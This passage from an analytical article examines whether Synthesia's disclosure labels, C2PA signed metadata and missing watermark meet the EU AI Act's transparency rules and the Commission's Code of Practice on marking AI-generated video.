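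When a customer builds the avatar into its own software, Synthesia may not control what appears on the screen. Anam also sells conversational avatars. According to its *AI avatar disclosure*, it builds a notice into the experiences it controls and tells customers who control their own interface to provide any required notice. That is practical, but the Commission expects providers to ensure that people are informed whoever the deployer is, so a provider that left the notice entirely to customers would be taking a risk.

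Synthesia has also put a conversational avatar on its own website. *Say Hello to Synthesia's New AI Press Officer* (Voica, 2026) introduces the avatar, which has Voica's face and voice and answers questions about the company. Synthesia is both provider and deployer here, so it must tell visitors that they are talking to AI. It may also have to label the avatar as a deepfake, because it copies a real person. The name "AI press officer" probably meets most of both requirements, provided visitors see it before the conversation begins.

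A feature that Synthesia added on 5 November is more worrying, because it lets users make a real-time clone that looks and sounds like them and share it with anyone by link. A client who opens the link could easily think they had joined a video call with the real person, and the user may not want to spoil the effect with a label. Synthesia therefore needs to build in a notice that appears whether or not the user adds one.

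## Whether Synthesia's invisible marking meets the code it signed

Customers decide about visible labels, but Synthesia has to put a machine-readable mark in the videos its software makes. By signing Section 1 of the Code, it promised to include both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in video that can circulate online. It has introduced the metadata. In late July it was still "exploring" the watermark, and it does not appear to have announced one by 2 December, when the transition period for existing systems ended.

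### How Synthesia helped to draft the Code

Synthesia took part in all three rounds of drafting. It said in its June post that it had given oral evidence, demonstrated its product to the chairs and vice-chairs of both working groups, and sent detailed written comments on each draft. It wanted a Code that was "proportionate and technically workable" for companies of any size. It named no amendment it had proposed, so it is hard to tell how much influence it had.

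Synthesia welcomed three features of the final text: the distinction between business videos and consumer social media, lighter detection duties for start-ups, and responsibility shared between model developers, deployers and platforms. Synthesia goes further than the Code on shared responsibility. Under the Code, a provider may use another company's marks and detection tools, and it isn't responsible if a customer or platform strips out metadata. But it must still ensure that its own output carries marks that survive ordinary processing. If a platform compresses a video and the only mark disappears, the provider is at least partly responsible.

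On 29 July, Synthesia (2026) announced that it was "among the first AI companies globally" to sign the code. The claim means little on its own, because about 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month, according to the European Commission. Synthesia stands out more among its direct competitors. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including 56 that had signed both sections. The signatories did not include the avatar companies HeyGen, D-ID and Colossyan, or ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

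Some non-signatories have nevertheless adopted techniques from the Code. Sood (2026) reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID* that ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its audio in June. That was a month before Synthesia signed the Code and said it was exploring a watermark.

### How signed metadata works and how it gets lost

Synthesia's metadata follows the C2PA standard, which stores facts about a file's history in a block of data called a manifest. When the software finishes rendering a video, it writes a manifest that records that AI generated the video and, usually, which tool made it and when. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the video's data that changes if the data changes. The software adds the hash to the manifest, signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and attaches a certificate identifying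 the signer. It then embeds the manifest in the video file.

Anyone with a C2PA checker can then test the file. The checker recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature. C2PA (2024) requires the manifest to be complete and unaltered, and the signer to be on one of the checker's lists of trusted signers.

The AI dubbing company Deepdub offers a checker that reports separately whether a file has a manifest and whether the signature is valid. The checker reports a missing manifest as an ordinary result, because most files have never had one. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show that a video is genuine.

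The signature makes tampering evident but can't stop anyone from removing the manifest. This often happens without bad intent. A platform may re-encode an uploaded video to save space and discard the manifest, or a customer may trim the video in an editor that doesn't support C2PA. A screen recording is a new file, so it never contains the original manifest.

The Act doesn't oblige platforms that merely host videos to keep the metadata. In its Guidelines, the European Commission only encourages them to preserve marks, and C2PA (2025) describes its standard as opt-in. How long a Synthesia video keeps its credentials therefore depends largely on where the customer publishes it.

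### How a watermark differs

Software builds a watermark into the picture or sound by changing the pixels or audio too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Because the pattern is spread through the content, enough of it can remain after someone alters the file. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's watermark as designed to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. Google DeepMind (2024) extended the method to video by watermarking every frame.

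Watermarks have weaknesses of their own. They usually hold less information than a manifest, and a detector can miss a faint mark or report one that isn't there. An attacker may try to erase the mark, or to discredit genuine footage by copying the mark onto it. The company that made the watermark usually owns the detector, whereas anyone can build a checker for C2PA.

The two techniques therefore work well together. Metadata provides a detailed, signed record while it stays attached, and the watermark can still identify the video once the metadata is gone. OpenAI uses both for this reason. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) also distinguishes the C2PA standard from watermarking and calls the combination "Durable Content Credentials".

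### What the Code requires for video

Section 1 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to sign and time-stamp the metadata and to use a watermark that is difficult to separate from the content. Signatories may also keep fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of each video that let them recognise copies, but fingerprints alone are not enough.

As far as is technically feasible, the marking must survive recompression, cropping, a change of file format, screen recording and filming of the screen with a camera. Signatories must also assess how well it resists deliberate attacks. The Code applies these requirements to the set of marks as a whole, so metadata can fail a screen-recording test if the watermark passes it.

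A signatory must provide a free way to detect each kind of mark it uses. It can run an online service, supply software, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. For metadata, Synthesia can rely heavily on C2PA's open standard and existing checkers. A watermark would need its own detector, whether Synthesia built it or used another company's. The tool must show people which kind of mark it found, and an online service must delete uploaded videos immediately after checking them.

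Detection must also work across companies, because a journalist with a suspicious video may not know which AI tool made it and can't reasonably try a hundred detectors. Signatories must therefore adopt at least one solution for watermarks by 2 February 2027. They can use a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content, join a shared detection service, or use another method that works comparably well.

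The Code allows a signatory to use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well against the Act's technical requirements. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the signatory may use documented internal tests as evidence, subject to the authorities' review.

C2PA metadata alone would be very unlikely to qualify, since it is lost in a screen recording. Synthesia might do better by combining it with fingerprinting, because it renders every video and could keep a fingerprint of each one. Synthesia would still have to show that the combination worked as well as a watermark, and it hasn't publicly argued that it does.

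### What Synthesia says it has done

On its help page, Synthesia tells customers that its C2PA signals "satisfy the provider-side marking duty" in Article 50(2). The Act alone might allow a single technique, but Synthesia has signed a Code in which signatories acknowledge that, in most cases, no single technique meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, less robust metadata is enough on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle. A marketing video that anyone can download isn't such a case. Synthesia's claim is therefore too strong, unless it uses another marking technique alongside the C2PA metadata.

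It is also unclear which copies of a video carry the metadata. On its help page, Synthesia describes the signals as "embedded in the file". But in the July announcement, it wrote that viewers could open the credentials from a menu in its video player, and that signed downloads would follow "later this year" to keep the credentials with the file. The help page is undated, so Synthesia may have written that passage after it began signing downloads, or it may have meant the copy on its own servers.

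The difference matters because many customers download their videos and put them on a training platform or YouTube. People who watch there never see Synthesia's player. If the download has no manifest and no watermark, they have nothing to check.

Synthesia also limits some of its claims to "relevant" or "eligible" videos without defining either word. It may mean to exclude videos with no AI-generated content, which would be reasonable. In its undated note on the feature, Synthesia sets no such limit and says it adds the metadata to videos customers generate or modify on the platform. It doesn't mention a watermark there.

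Synthesia's release notes show little sign of further progress. The ten entries in its *Product updates* dated between 28 October and 10 November cover new avatar features, settings and editing tools, but not watermarking or signed downloads. The October notes collected in Releasebot's *Synthesia Release Notes* (2026) also omit both, and Synthesia does not appear to have announced either elsewhere by 2 December.

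This doesn't establish a breach, because a company can add a watermark without announcing it or users noticing, and could introduce signed downloads in a routine update. An unannounced watermark would only partly meet the Code, though, because signatories must also explain how others can use the detector. If Synthesia still marked its videos only with metadata after 2 December, it would have fallen short of the Code unless it could prove that its alternative worked equally well. The authorities would then have to decide separately whether it had breached the Act.

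Synthesia would struggle to argue that watermarking video isn't feasible. Google has done it since 2024, and ElevenLabs's use of SynthID shows that Google makes at least its audio watermark available to other companies. Another signatory, the French AI developer Mistral, released both layers and a public verification page on the day of the deadline, according to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. Mistral turned the marks on by default in its assistant, Vibe, but left them optional for customers who use its models through an API, whereas Synthesia adds its metadata automatically.

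### Syren and live avatars

Some of Synthesia's newer products may not have qualified for the transition period, which covers only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Synthesia's *Introducing Syren* presents a new video engine that makes whole videos from a prompt, some with a realistic presenter. Synthesia launched Syren on 9 October. If Syren is a separate AI system, Synthesia had to mark its output from that day.

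Syren is arguably a separate system, since it runs on a new model and does much more than animate an avatar reading a script. But Synthesia sells it as part of the same platform. According to Synthesia's *Motion Graphics*, the underlying model first powered a tool for animated charts and diagrams, released before the full launch. The announcement is undated, but if that tool was available before August, Synthesia could argue that Syren extends an existing system.

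The answer affects only videos made between 9 October and 2 December. Synthesia may also have applied its automatic metadata to Syren from the start. If so, the dispute would be about the missing second layer.

Since 10 November, Syren has also been able to use Seedance, an outside video model, for cinematic scenes. Synthesia may rely on marks that the model's developer adds, but it remains responsible for the finished video. A watermark applied after rendering would partly solve this problem, because it would cover the whole video whichever model produced each scene.

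Live avatars raise a different problem because there may be no finished file to sign. The European Commission accepts that real-time content may go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, viewers know the content is AI-generated, and nobody records or shares it. Synthesia's conversational avatars could meet these conditions in some settings. But C2PA now supports live video streams, which makes it harder to claim that marking isn't feasible, and the exemption ends if someone saves the conversation.

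### Business videos and smaller companies

Synthesia reasonably argues that business videos circulate differently from posts on consumer social media. A video about expense claims on a company's training site reaches a known audience, and few people would try to pass it off as news.

However, the Guidelines exempt business applications only if their output is strictly technical, so the exemption would not cover an onboarding video or a message from the chief executive.

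A more useful concession in the Code lets a signatory restrict its detection tool to a small number of people if safeguards limit the video to them and keep it from spreading to the public. Synthesia could perhaps do this for a corporate customer that had disabled downloads and public links. But other customers use the same software for advertisements and public websites, so Synthesia needs a public detection tool anyway. It would also still have to apply both layers of marking to videos with restricted detection.

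The relief for smaller companies is modest too. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who make very large numbers of detection requests, if the tool is expensive to run. It must still give ordinary users free access, and it can never charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. Synthesia advertises more than 2 million users but doesn't say how many are active each month, so it's unclear whether it qualifies.

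Cost is a factor under the Act, but the Guidelines treat technical feasibility as an objective question that doesn't depend on one company's resources. Being allowed to use other companies' marks, detectors and test results helps small providers more in practice. This weakens the argument that two layers are too much for a smaller company, although licensing and running them still costs money.

### What ISO 42001 certification shows

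Synthesia cites its ISO 42001 certification as evidence that it is ready for the new rules. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, division of responsibilities and internal reviews. Certification means that an independent auditor found that Synthesia's management system meets the standard, but the auditor didn't necessarily check whether a downloaded video has valid credentials or whether a watermark survives compression.

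The certification can still help with the Code's paperwork. Signatories must train the relevant staff and document how they carry out each measure, and they may reuse existing processes and documents that meet the same requirements. But they must also test their marking and detection under realistic conditions, before launching a system and regularly afterwards, and Synthesia's certificates don't replace those tests.
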